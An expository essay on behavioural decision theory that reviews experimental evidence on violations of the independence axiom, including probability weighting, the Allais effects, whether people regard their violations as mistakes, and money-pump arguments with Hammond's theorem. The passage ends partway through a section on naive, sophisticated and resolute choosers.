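*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. For gains, the average utility function is roughly u(x) = x^0.67. The average sensitivity to probability is 0.68, where 1 means no distortion and lower values mean the weighting function w is flatter in the middle and steeper at the ends. The average elevation, which measures overall optimism or pessimism, is 0.98, where 1 is neutral.

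Putting these averages into one of the common formulas,

w(p) = 0.98p^0.68 / (0.98p^0.68 + (1 − p)^0.68),

gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4% and a 90% chance a weight of about 81%. Someone with these values would make the common ratio switch with 3,000 and 4,000. The utility ratio u(3,000)/u(4,000) is 0.82, which lies between w(0.8) = 0.72 and w(0.2)/w(0.25) = 0.87. (This is only an illustration, since the pooled estimates came from several different formulas.)

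Estimates vary a lot around these averages. Imai and colleagues predict a 99% probability that a new study would find sensitivity below 1, but the likely values cover a wide range. Study characteristics explain only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity and elevation. The best predictor is the question format. For example, studies that use lists of choices find less curvature and lower sensitivity than studies that use single choices. Other differences between the studies could be responsible, but if the format itself matters, then the estimates don't describe a fixed taste that people bring to the laboratory.

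Imai and colleagues suspect that much of what looks like probability weighting comes from difficulty processing the problem. They cite an experiment by Ryan Oprea in which people showed the same insensitivity when he removed the risk but kept the complexity. In another experiment, by Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider, the insensitivity disappeared when people could also sample outcomes from the gambles. A fitted weighting function can therefore describe people's choices accurately without showing that they care about probabilities in a nonlinear way.

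It also helps to have a precise way of describing the curve. Nascimento, Ng and Gonzalez (2025), in *Measuring Probabilistic Risk Attitudes*, propose two measures that researchers can compute from any weighting function they have already estimated. Attractiveness is the motivational side, how much a chance appeals to a person, and discriminability is the cognitive side, how well the person tells probabilities apart. An earlier version by Nascimento Junior (2021), in *Essays on Behavioral Finance*, defines attractiveness as the area between w(p) and p, counted as negative where w(p) is lower. Discriminability between two probabilities q₁ and q₂ is

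[w(q₂) − w(q₁)] − (q₂ − q₁).

For Tversky and Kahneman's median subject, the step from 10% to 50% gets a weight of 0.235, compared with a change in probability of 0.40, so discriminability over that range is −0.165. From 99% to 100%, discriminability is +0.078.

The condition for the standard common consequence effect concerns discriminability, because it compares the last step in probability up to certainty with an equal step lower down. Attractiveness alone is less informative. For example, w(p) = p² has an attractiveness of −1/6, which is quite pessimistic, but it never produces a common ratio switch.

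### Racetracks and insurance

Horse races raise the same identification problem on a larger scale. Bets on outsiders lose more on average than bets on favourites. Bettors may still back outsiders because their utility function is convex, so that extra money becomes more valuable as winnings grow, or because they overweight small chances. Bets on the winner can't distinguish between these explanations, because either one can fit the relationship between a horse's chances and its payout.

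Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, studied bets that combine several events, such as naming the first two horses in order. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% chance pays $8 per dollar staked and a 1% chance pays $50. A combined bet that requires two 10% events has a 1% chance of winning. It should also pay $50 if convex utility explains the prices, but 8 × 8 = $64 if bettors overweight each 10% chance separately. Snowberg and Wolfers found that overweighting predicted the prices of combined bets better than convex utility did.

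But the test works only if bettors weight each stage separately. If they first worked out the overall chance of 1% and then overweighted it, the combined bet would again pay $50, and the test could not distinguish the two explanations. So the result supports probability weighting together with a failure of the principle of compound lotteries.

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied how much American households paid to lower their insurance deductibles, the part of a claim that the household covers itself. A household that overweights the chance of a claim but has linear utility will pay exactly twice as much to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500 as from $500 to $250, because the first reduction saves twice as much money. If its utility is concave, it will pay more than twice as much, because a dollar matters more after a larger loss.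 Choices from menus of deductibles can therefore separate probability weighting from utility curvature. Barseghyan and colleagues found that substantial overweighting of small probabilities was important in explaining the households' caution.

Households don't know their true chance of making a claim, and bettors don't know a horse's true chance of winning, so both may misjudge the odds. Someone who misjudges the odds can still obey the independence axiom. Curvature alone can't easily explain the choices seen in the field, but those choices are weaker evidence about the axiom than the laboratory results are.

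### Do weights depend on rank?

Rank-dependent utility also predicts that a person's trade-off between two prizes can change when a third prize changes rank. Take a gamble with a 40% chance of X, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, where Z is the lowest prize. If X is greater than Y, the weight on Y is w(0.7) − w(0.4), which is 0.16 with Tversky and Kahneman's function. If X falls below Y, the weight on Y becomes w(0.3), or 0.32. The weight on Z stays at 0.47. A person with linear utility would therefore accept a fall of up to 35 cents in Z for an extra dollar in Y when X is the top prize, and up to 68 cents when Y is.

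Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, measured such trade-offs directly and found no evidence that they changed with the ranking. Standard estimates of the weighting function imply a change about ten times larger than Bernheim and Sprenger observed. The weights did respond nonlinearly to the probabilities, so a nearly linear w can't explain the lack of change.

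Bernheim and Sprenger did not find the pattern of dominated choices predicted by the original prospect theory, which is the obvious alternative without rank dependence. They suggest instead that people dislike complexity. According to McGranaghan and colleagues, one of the findings was that people preferred a gamble with two outcomes to a similar one that split a payment into two equally likely payments with the same average.

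In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (2020), Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues reply that the experiment measured shortcuts rather than preferences. For example, a person balancing a change in Y against a change in Z can ignore X, because X is the same in both gambles, and their answer will then not depend on X's rank. Abdellaoui and colleagues argue that earlier experiments that avoided such shortcuts confirmed rank dependence. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger defended the robustness of the original result in 2022.

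The defence is a plausible account of what the subjects were doing, but if people take this shortcut whenever two gambles share an outcome, rank-dependent utility will predict those choices badly, whatever the subjects' underlying preferences are. This dispute doesn't affect the trade-off method. Wakker and Deneffe show that its utility measurements remain correct even if each probability has its own weight regardless of rank.

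### Beyond the classic questions

The follow-up study by McGranaghan and colleagues, which they published in February 2026, presents a broader challenge. They noticed that the common ratio and common consequence tests can share most of their options:

| Option | Outcomes (otherwise nothing) |
| --- | --- |
| A | $27 for sure |
| B | 90% chance of $35 |
| B′ | 90% chance of $27, 9% chance of $35 |
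| C | 10% chance of $27 |
| D | 9% chance of $35 |

The choices between A and B and between C and D form a common ratio test. Replacing B with B′ makes it a common consequence test. B′ is also a mixture, with a 90% chance of playing A and a 10% chance of playing B, so independence implies that someone indifferent between A and B should find B′ exactly as good as either.

McGranaghan and colleagues varied B's chance of winning and the scaling factor (0.1 in this example) across 20 settings. Each of the 2,102 participants faced four of them. The smaller prize was fixed, and participants named the larger prize that would make the two options in a comparison equally good. A lower answer means the participant was more willing to take the risk. The table shows the average gaps between answers at four of the settings. A positive gap is a common ratio effect, a common consequence effect or a liking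 for mixtures, depending on the column.

| B's chance of winning | Scaling factor | Common ratio gap | Common consequence gap | Mixture gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.2 | $4.22 | $3.37 | $0.54 |
| 80% | 0.3 | $6.26 | $2.93 | $1.87 |
| 50% | 0.2 | $4.57 | −$3.65 | $8.74 |
| 30% | 0.1 | $5.68 | −$10.60 | $11.32 |

Gaps larger than about $1.50 are statistically significant. The first two rows are close to the standard questions, and both classic effects appear there. In the last two rows, the common ratio effect remains, the common consequence effect reverses, and people like the mixture. Apart from noise, the common ratio gap is the sum of the other two gaps, so people must like mixtures if the common ratio effect is positive and the common consequence effect is negative.

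The last row shows how strong this liking can be. Participants compared $9 for sure with a gamble that had a 90% chance of $9, a 3% chance of a larger prize and a 7% chance of nothing. The two options have the same expected value when the larger prize is $30. On average, participants required only about $24, so they would accept a slightly unfavourable gamble. Shubatt and Yang's finding that valuations drift towards the middle of the range can't explain this, because the middle of the list was $34 and the drift would have raised the average answer.

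The same participants also chose between these options, and the same patterns appeared. McGranaghan and colleagues had picked the prizes so that any bias from noise would roughly cancel out.

The older experiments mostly missed the reversal because they often reused the same probabilities. Of the 81 common consequence experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, 34 used Allais's probabilities. In those, standard switches exceeded reverse ones by 17 percentage points on average. In the other 47, reverse switches were more common by 3 points. The effect shrinks less in common ratio experiments, where standard switches exceed reverse ones by 30 points with Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and by 19 points with others.

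The averages don't describe most individuals. The most frequent combination, a common ratio effect with a reversed common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures, accounted for only 15% of observations. Another 21% showed both classic effects. McGranaghan and colleagues had people repeat some valuations, and from these they estimate that noise accounts for about 70% of the variation in the common ratio and common consequence gaps.

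No leading theory predicts the most frequent combination. With the usual kind of weighting function, rank-dependent utility implies both classic effects at every setting. Gul's disappointment aversion and cautious expected utility imply that people are neutral towards such mixtures. McGranaghan and colleagues fitted prospect theory with a much more flexible weighting function, but the theory still matched the average valuations poorly.

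### Upside potential

McGranaghan and colleagues therefore propose a new model, in which people care about a gamble's "upside potential". A person first decides which outcomes count as winning. The value of a gamble is then

Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) + (chance of winning something) × Σ pᵢk(xᵢ),

where the second sum covers only the winning outcomes and k(x) is how much the person values winning x. The first part is expected utility. The second part breaks the independence axiom because it multiplies probabilities together.

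In the simplest case, every positive amount counts as winning, and u(x) and k(x) both equal x. Here is how someone with these preferences would value one set of connected gambles:

| Option | Expected prize | Chance of winning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: $15 for sure | 15 | 1 | 15 + 15 = 30 |
| B: 50% chance of $40 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| B′: 80% chance of $15, 10% chance of $40 | 16 | 0.9 | 16 + 14.4 = 30.4 |
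| C: 20% chance of $15 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 |
| D: 10% chance of $40 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 |

The person is indifferent between A and B but prefers the mixture to both. The mixture has a higher expected prize than A and only a slightly lower chance of winning. The person also prefers D to C, which is a common ratio effect. It occurs because only the second part of the formula makes this person cautious, and scaling down all the probabilities shrinks that part faster than the first.

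With these prizes and probabilities, the simplest case doesn't reverse the common consequence effect. To match the data, McGranaghan and colleagues need k(x) to be S-shaped, rising slowly for small prizes, then quickly, then slowly again. A five-parameter version explains 76% of the variation in the 60 average valuations, and a three-parameter version explains 52%. The model rules out nearly half of the logically possible combinations of the three effects, and the rest cover an estimated 81% of people's preferences once noise is removed.

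The model fits well, but McGranaghan and colleagues built it after seeing the data and tested it on the same data, and they call it a post-hoc rationalisation. Some earlier experiments found a common ratio effect between gambles with equal expected values, which the model can explain only if u is convex, contrary to what economists usually assume. The model also doesn't cover losses, and k may change with the stakes. For example, winning $30 might feel like a lot when the other prizes are similar, but like very little when they are ten times larger.

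The hardest question is what counts as winning. If any positive amount counts, the chance of winning is 1 in every gamble that always pays something, and the formula reduces to expected utility. The model then predicts that people will obey the axiom whenever they can't end up with nothing. But subjects in Jain and Nielsen's main experiment, where the lowest prize was $10, often violated it. The model could accommodate this if subjects regarded $10 as a failure to win, but it would need a rule for predicting when people will see a prize that way.

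## Whether people regard their violations as mistakes

When Allais put his questions to Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage's choices violated the axiom. After thinking them over, Savage changed his choices to obey the axiom and concluded that he had corrected an error. Allais believed that a careful person could make Savage's original choices, think them over and still not consider them a mistake.

If most people change their choices once they see the conflict with the axiom, as Savage did, their violations are little evidence against it as a standard of rationality. If people keep their choices after hearing the case for the axiom, expected utility theory may be the wrong standard, since *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) argues that such people regard their violations as rational. Both inferences are uncertain, because people may change their choices to please an experimenter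 or keep them because they didn't follow the argument.

Allais, whose claim was about rational people, wrote of an "experimental definition of rationality". Mongin takes this to mean that experimenters should record people's considered judgements as well as their choices, and pay special attention to those whose judgements show them to be rational. A few of Allais's followers ran experiments of this kind in the 1970s, but most later researchers only counted switches.

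### Arguing with people who switch

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the common consequence test. Anyone who broke the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and anyone who obeyed it read Allais's argument for the usual violation. When everyone chose again, violations were still the most common pattern. The result became famous, but the prizes were hypothetical and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis.

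Humphrey and Kruse published a larger version in 2024, with 147 students at the University of Osnabrück and real payments. They described each lottery as 100 numbered tickets. In both pairs of lotteries, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a student chose, so under the axiom only the first 25 tickets should have affected the choice. Students answered the two questions among 28 others, read the argument against their choices, and then answered both again.

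Before the arguments, 60 students violated the axiom, and switches in the two directions were about equally common. Afterwards 61 did, but 50 of them made the standard switch and 11 the reverse one. The total barely changed because 32 students stopped violating the axiom and 33 others started.

Savage's argument persuaded at least as large a share of its readers as Allais's did, although Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's was more persuasive. They point out that 31 students went from obeying the axiom to making the standard switch, while only 16 went the other way. But many more students could have made the first move. Allais's argument went to the 87 students who had obeyed the axiom, and 36% of them adopted the switch he defended. Savage's went to the 60 who had broken the axiom, and 53% of them came to obey it. Among those who had started with the standard switch, the published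 counts imply that between 38% and 48% came to obey the axiom.

It's also unclear how much of the change in students' choices came from persuasion. People often change their answers when they repeat a question, and every student read an argument, so there was no comparison group that chose twice without reading one. Pressure to agree with the experimenter seems a smaller problem. In a separate experiment, Kruse showed some people both arguments and others only the one against their choices, and this difference didn't affect how often they switched.

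The experiment shows that explaining the axiom to people doesn't eliminate the violations. Seventeen students made the standard switch, read an argument against it and made it again. Some may have rejected the argument and others may not have understood it, but the experiment can't show which students did which.

### Choosing the axiom as a rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reversed the order. They asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow before showing them any lotteries. The laboratory experiment had 110 subjects and three stages:

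1. Subjects looked at 18 rules, which the experimenters presented in an intuitive, graphical form, and selected the ones they wanted to follow. Six were standard axioms, including independence and transitivity. Six were the opposites of those axioms, and six were distractors. Selecting a rule had consequences, because the computer could later apply it to a choice that counted for payment, overriding what the subject had chosen.
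2. Subjects chose between lotteries. Seventeen of these decisions could reveal a violation of one of the axioms, and three of the 17 concerned independence.
3. Subjects saw every conflict between a rule they had selected and a choice they had made. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

On average, subjects selected 85% of the axioms and 10% of the opposites. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%. The opposites were included as a check, and the low rates at which subjects selected them show that they didn't just accept whatever rule the experimenter offered.

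However, selecting an axiom didn't make people any more likely to obey it. Subjects broke it in 30% of the relevant decisions when they had selected it and 24% when they hadn't. This left plenty of conflicts for the third stage:

| What happened to the conflict | Selected axiom | Selected opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject changed the choice to fit the rule | 218 (47%) | 25 (20%) |
| Subject dropped the rule | 59 (13%) | 44 (35%) |
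| Conflict remained | 191 (41%) | 55 (44%) |
| Total | 468 | 124 |

When people resolved a conflict between a choice and an axiom, they usually changed the choice and kept the axiom. When the conflict was with a rule that stated the opposite of an axiom, they more often dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

The evidence that people regard violations of independence in particular as mistakes is weaker. Three quarters of the subjects who selected the axiom then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% dropped the axiom, and about half did neither, although changing a choice took little effort.

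The opposite rules also represent Allais's position poorly. He wanted people to be free to value security when it mattered to them, not to do the reverse of what independence requires. Subjects could keep that freedom by not selecting the axiom, yet a striking 83% selected it. But they did so after seeing the rule in general terms, before they had met a lottery in which following it might seem unattractive. Allais's examples are famous because they make people hesitate about a principle that sounds reasonable in the abstract.

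### Which violations people correct

Other researchers have often treated the 2022 result as conclusive for axioms in general. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) examined 86 works that cite it and found that 64% use it as evidence that people regard violations as mistakes or want to correct them. They then reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time.

The original analysis pooled all the decisions, so axioms with more test questions counted for more, as did subjects with more conflicts. It also treated several decisions by one person as if they came from different people. Bayle and colleagues corrected for these problems as far as the design allowed and confirmed that people select each of the six axioms more often than its opposite. But the greater willingness to revise choices came from only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives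 (the condition about adding options to a menu). The original statistical method also shows it for a third axiom, branching, but not for independence.

Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested independence separately in a larger online experiment, where 75% of people selected the axiom and 25% selected its opposite. Those who selected the axiom broke it in 42% of decisions, against 29% for those who didn't, though the difference is not significant when Bayle and colleagues compare people instead of single decisions. In the third stage, people changed 31% of the choices that conflicted with independence so as to obey it, and the same share of the choices that conflicted with its opposite. So people who had endorsed independence were no more likely to change their choices to follow it than others were to follow a rule that contradicts it.

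Bayle and colleagues conclude that violations of independence are best understood as a rejection of the axiom, in line with the results of Slovic and Tversky and of Humphrey and Kruse. This goes further than their evidence. The same method finds no special tendency to correct violations of dominance, the principle that one shouldn't take a lottery when a plainly better one is available, even though almost nobody rejects that principle on reflection. If the test can't detect that violations of dominance are mistakes, its failure to detect this for independence is weak evidence that people reject the axiom. The comparison group in the laboratory data is also small, since only 14% of the 110 subjects selected the opposite of independence.

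Bayle and colleagues suggest another explanation: some axioms are harder to apply. Transitivity and the menu condition concern simple lotteries. Independence, dominance and branching, as Nielsen and Rehbeck tested them, required subjects to think about lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. People may fail to see why their choices conflict with such a rule even when someone points it out. If so, they persist because they don't understand what they are being asked to correct, not because they reject the axiom. The data fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for the axiom as a standard.

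Bayle and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 451 people, using only the menu condition. People again revised their choices more often to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite, but the rates were only 21% and 7%. Of the participants, 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both. Because so many people selected contradictory rules, it's hard to treat selecting a rule online as a considered judgement.

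### Lotteries without the risk

People might also break the axiom because lotteries are hard to evaluate, whatever they think of the axiom. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested a version of this idea using what he calls deterministic mirrors, which look like lotteries but involve no risk.

In one of his tasks, people see 100 boxes, of which 90 contain $25 and 10 contain nothing. The lottery pays the contents of one box chosen at random, while the mirror pays the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is always $22.50. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

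Oprea tested two patterns that prospect theory describes, not independence or the common ratio effect. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, with the reverse for losses, and they give losses more weight than gains. The results still matter for the axiom because probability weighting is the usual explanation of the first pattern and the leading explanation of the standard switch. If people show the first pattern even when there are no probabilities to weight, the weights may not represent a taste that anyone would want to defend.

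In the main experiment, 184 participants valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The gain and loss pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one setting tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came from attitudes to risk alone, people would show them in the lotteries but not in the mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. Simplifying the arithmetic made little difference, so Oprea suspects that people avoid the effort of working the problem out and settle for a rough guess. Among students with five times the stakes, the gain and loss pattern was only 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was only 54% as strong.

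Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied in 2025 that many participants had been confused. Simonsohn summarises their case on the blog Data Colada. Before the tasks, participants answered questions about how the payments worked, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In the whole sample, 21% of people gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments by other researchers.

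Confusion can produce Oprea's pattern in two ways. Some people may have taken the mirrors for lotteries, and others may have answered carelessly. Careless answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale. On a scale from $0 to $25, the middle is far too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too low for one worth $22.50, so careless people appear to overweight small chances and underweight large ones. Someone who is careless with lotteries will probably be careless with mirrors too, which could explain the correlation.

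In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that his critics got their result by looking at the median. Even among people who made no errors on the questions, the *average* valuation of the mirrors deviates from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, as do about three quarters of individual deviations. Their valuations of lotteries and mirrors also remain correlated. He also argues that the questions were meant to train people, who had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. Error rates on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half during the training, and only 10% of people gave answers to all three that were consistent with confusing mirrors and lotteries.

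The argument about averages doesn't rule out careless answering, because careless answers would pull the average in the same direction. When the correct value is $2.50 and the scale starts at zero, most errors have to be too high. Oprea could accept this and say that careless valuation is the kind of mistake he has in mind. The disagreement is then about how common it was in the older experiments that made prospect theory famous. Simonsohn thinks it was much less common in those experiments, because the tasks were simpler and the answers more coherent. Experiments with simple choices between mirrors could help, but they have given conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically, while Wu found large differences.

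Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, makes a different objection. He accepts that people can show the same patterns without risk, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory from general principles of perception, such as sensitivity to changes, which they expected to apply outside risk as well. They also didn't think the patterns were rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". On Wakker's reading, complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do, and isn't evidence against such weighting. Part of the disagreement is over the word "preference", which Oprea uses only for rankings that reflect a person's welfare, while economists normally use it for whatever people choose.

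Wakker and Oprea agree that the patterns are mistakes. Wakker adds that risk differs importantly from other domains because the outcomes of a lottery exclude each other, which he thinks makes independence rational. But Allais rejected this old argument, and mirrors can't settle the dispute. The money-pump arguments in the next section are another attempt to settle it.

### The common ratio effect once people understand the task

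The same behaviour might be a preference in lotteries and a mistake in mirrors. For example, someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will apply their real attitude to risk where there is no risk. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) investigated this for the common ratio effect, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. Kirby Nielsen, one of the researchers, also ran the 2022 experiment on choosing axioms.

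In a typical first pair, people choose between $25 for sure and an 80% chance of $30. The second pair divides both probabilities by five. The riskless version of the first pair offers $25 or 0.8 × $30, both for sure, with the second amount shown as a formula. The riskless version of the second pair offers 0.2 × $25 or 0.2 × 0.8 × $30. The correct choices are $25 and $5, since the alternatives are worth $24 and $4.80. In half of the tasks, the sure amount is $1 below the gamble's expected value instead of $1 above it, so the other option is correct. If people choose the "safe" option more often in the first riskless pair than in the second, they must be making errors.

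The main experiment had 999 participants, who all filled in tables stating the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it would pay. One group did this after making all their choices, and the rest just before each choice. Later experiments added reminders that the riskless tasks involved no risk, or used a format close to Oprea's. The common ratio effect in the table below is the percentage-point drop in the share choosing the safer option.

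| Version | Risky tasks | Riskless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tables after all choices | 17 | 14 |
| Table before each choice | 15 | 6 |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 14 | 8 |
| Oprea's format | 14 | 4 |
| Oprea's format with reminder | 10 | 2 |

The first row resembles Oprea's result, but it doesn't establish that the common ratio effect is mostly a mistake, because the riskless effect shrank far more than the risky one whenever the experimenters made the absence of risk clearer. It shrank more because it was much larger in tasks that people mistook for risky ones. When people filled in the tables before choosing, they described 12% of the riskless tasks as risky. The effect was 23 points in those tasks, compared with only 4 in the tasks they recognised as riskless.

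These experiments also bear on the dispute about Oprea's training questions. People who made errors on Bernheim and colleagues' own practice questions were much more likely to misread the riskless tasks later, even after being corrected. In the version with Oprea's format, people who made no errors on the practice questions showed a common ratio effect of 16 points in the risky tasks and none in the riskless ones. People who made errors showed an effect of 10 points in the risky tasks and 4 in the riskless ones. If carelessness caused the effect in both kinds of task, the careful people should have shown a smaller effect in the risky tasks, but they showed a larger one.

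In Oprea's own data, by contrast, people who made more errors also deviated more in lotteries. The results may differ because people gave their answers in different ways. Random answers on a valuation scale look like probability weighting, but random choices between two options push the share in each pair towards 50%, which tends to hide a difference between the pairs.

People also seem to think differently about the two kinds of task. In the experiment with reminders, 82% said they had made calculations in the riskless tasks, compared with 48% in the risky ones. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people behave similarly in the two mostly because they mistake riskless tasks for risky ones. They also find some support for two other explanations. People may avoid options whose value they aren't sure they have calculated correctly, and some may knowingly treat the riskless options as lotteries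 to save effort. None of these explanations implies that the choices between real lotteries are mistakes.

Misunderstanding the lotteries doesn't seem to cause the violations either. People who filled in their tables before choosing made an error in 11% of the tables for risky tasks. The common ratio effect was larger when the tables were correct (15 points) than when they weren't (8 points).

The researchers also asked people how confident they were in each choice, since low confidence might mean that they suspected a mistake. Among choices rated below 50 out of 100, the common ratio effect was reversed, at −15 points, compared with +19 for the rest. Bernheim and colleagues don't accept the face-value interpretation, that people who *don't* show the effect are the ones making mistakes. In a follow-up, they asked 600 people to explain their least confident answers by rating eight possible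 reasons. For risky choices, low confidence mostly reflected the possibility that the gamble might not pay off. The top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky in 50% of cases, and one that implied a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or using a bad shortcut, in only 22%. The 22% rose to 38% when the confidence question was worded more precisely.

Bernheim and colleagues don't claim that the risky choices are free of mistakes, and their tests would miss some. In the riskless tasks, where one answer is always correct, a quarter of the wrong choices came with a correctly completed table. Noise could also cause some of the common ratio effect, a question the researchers deliberately set aside.

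They also never showed people their own switches or asked them to reconsider. Each person answered a random selection of the questions, so many never saw both pairs of the same test. The results are strong evidence that the common ratio effect isn't merely due to people misreading the lotteries. To find out whether people would defend switching, an experimenter would have to give the arguments for and against it to people who have shown that they understand both pairs, and include a group that chooses again without the arguments.

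## Money-pump arguments for the independence axiom

Violations of the axiom could be mistakes even if the people who make them never change their minds. One argument for this uses a money pump, which is a series of trades, known in advance, in which an agent pays for what it could have kept for free. If an otherwise rational agent would make such trades because of its preferences, defenders of the argument conclude that those preferences are irrational. They hold that the possibility of such trades is enough, even if no one ever offers them.

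The oldest money pump exploits cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955 in which a job candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges the candidate holds contract A again and is $60 poorer. An agent that violates only the independence axiom has a consistent ranking of lotteries, so this pump doesn't work on it. To exploit it, a trader has to wait for a chance event that changes which lotteries are left.

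### Paying twice for the same ticket

An agent with the usual common ratio preferences prefers 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Two tickets depend on the same draw, which makes both worthless with 75% probability. Otherwise, the 3,000 ticket pays 3,000, and the 4,000 ticket gives an 80% chance of 4,000. The agent starts with the 3,000 ticket and knows which trades it will be offered.

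1. Before the draw, a trader offers the 4,000 ticket in exchange for the 3,000 ticket and a fee of 10. The agent compares a 20% chance of 4,000 with a 25% chance of 3,000, and pays.
2. The draw takes place. If the tickets are worthless, there are no more trades.
3. If the tickets are valid, the trader offers the 3,000 ticket back for another 10. The agent compares 3,000 for sure with an 80% chance of 4,000, and pays again.

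| | Keeps the 3,000 ticket | Accepts every trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets worthless (75%) | 0 | −10 |
| Tickets valid (25%) | 3,000 | 2,980 |

The agent ends up worse off in both cases than if it had ignored the trader. Call this the switch-back pump.

The fees must be small enough not to reverse the agent's preferences. Gustafsson assumes that such a fee always exists, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to give up at least a tiny amount for it. In this example, the fees don't have to be tiny. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject would value the 4,000 ticket at about 870 before the draw and the 3,000 ticket at about 740. After a valid draw, the values would be about 2,270 and 3,000.

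### The premises and Hammond's theorem

Whether an agent falls for the pump depends on how it deals with choices that come in stages. Three conditions matter:

- Reduction (the principle of compound lotteries): only the final probabilities matter to the agent, not the number of stages. Without this, the common ratio preferences wouldn't tell us what it does before the draw.
- Separability: at each later point, the agent chooses only by what is still possible from there. After a valid draw, it ignores the fact that the tickets could have been worthless.
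- Dynamic consistency: the agent later carries out the plan that it judged best at the start.

The agent in the switch-back pump satisfies reduction and separability but not dynamic consistency. Its favourite plan was to buy the 4,000 ticket and keep it.

A theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988 implies that an agent that violates independence must violate at least one of the three conditions. The proof compares two decision problems, for any lotteries P, Q and R and any probability a above 0. In the early problem, the agent chooses at the start between the mixtures aP + (1 − a)R and aQ + (1 − a)R. In the late problem, a chance event comes first. With probability 1 − a the agent gets R, and with probability a it chooses between P and Q.

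1. By separability, P is an acceptable choice in the late problem exactly when P ≽ Q, because R is no longer possible by then.
2. By reduction, planning to choose P in the late problem amounts to the lottery aP + (1 − a)R, and planning to choose Q amounts to aQ + (1 − a)R. The two problems therefore offer the same lotteries.
3. By dynamic consistency, the later choice must match the agent's ranking of those lotteries at the start. So P is acceptable in the late problem exactly when aP + (1 − a)R ≽ aQ + (1 − a)R.

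Steps 1 and 3 give two conditions for the same choice, so the conditions must be equivalent. Their equivalence is the independence axiom.

Hammond used different labels in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), which have caused some confusion. Hammond explains in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992) that "consistency" means treating what remains of a decision tree as a decision problem in its own right, which is separability. "Consequentialism" means that the shape of the tree doesn't matter. If two trees make the same final lotteries available, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same lotteries in both. This covers both reduction and dynamic consistency. Other decision theorists use "consequentialism" to mean separability.

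Hammond also requires the agent's rule to cover every possible finite decision tree. With this addition, his conditions also imply that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking. Completeness follows directly, because the rule must name at least one acceptable option at every choice. But the conditions don't imply continuity, so they don't imply expected utility on their own. For example, an agent could always maximise the chance of the best outcome and consider the chance of the second-best one only to break ties. It would satisfy all of Hammond's conditions, but no utility function could represent its preferences.

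A later version, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022), presents the conditions as a way of avoiding foreseeable errors. Hammond borrows an example that Savage used to explain why he had changed his mind about Allais's choices. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small until he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. The example is persuasive because the price of the car is irrelevant to the value of the radio, but Allais's defenders dispute whether the risks an agent has already run are irrelevant in the same way.

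### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A naive chooser ranks the available plans at the start and begins the best one without considering whether it will follow through. In the switch-back pump, it pays for the 4,000 ticket and then pays to get rid of it. Pumps that work only on naive choosers are weak arguments, as Gustafsson acknowledges, because the agent could avoid the loss with a little foresight and without changing its preferences.

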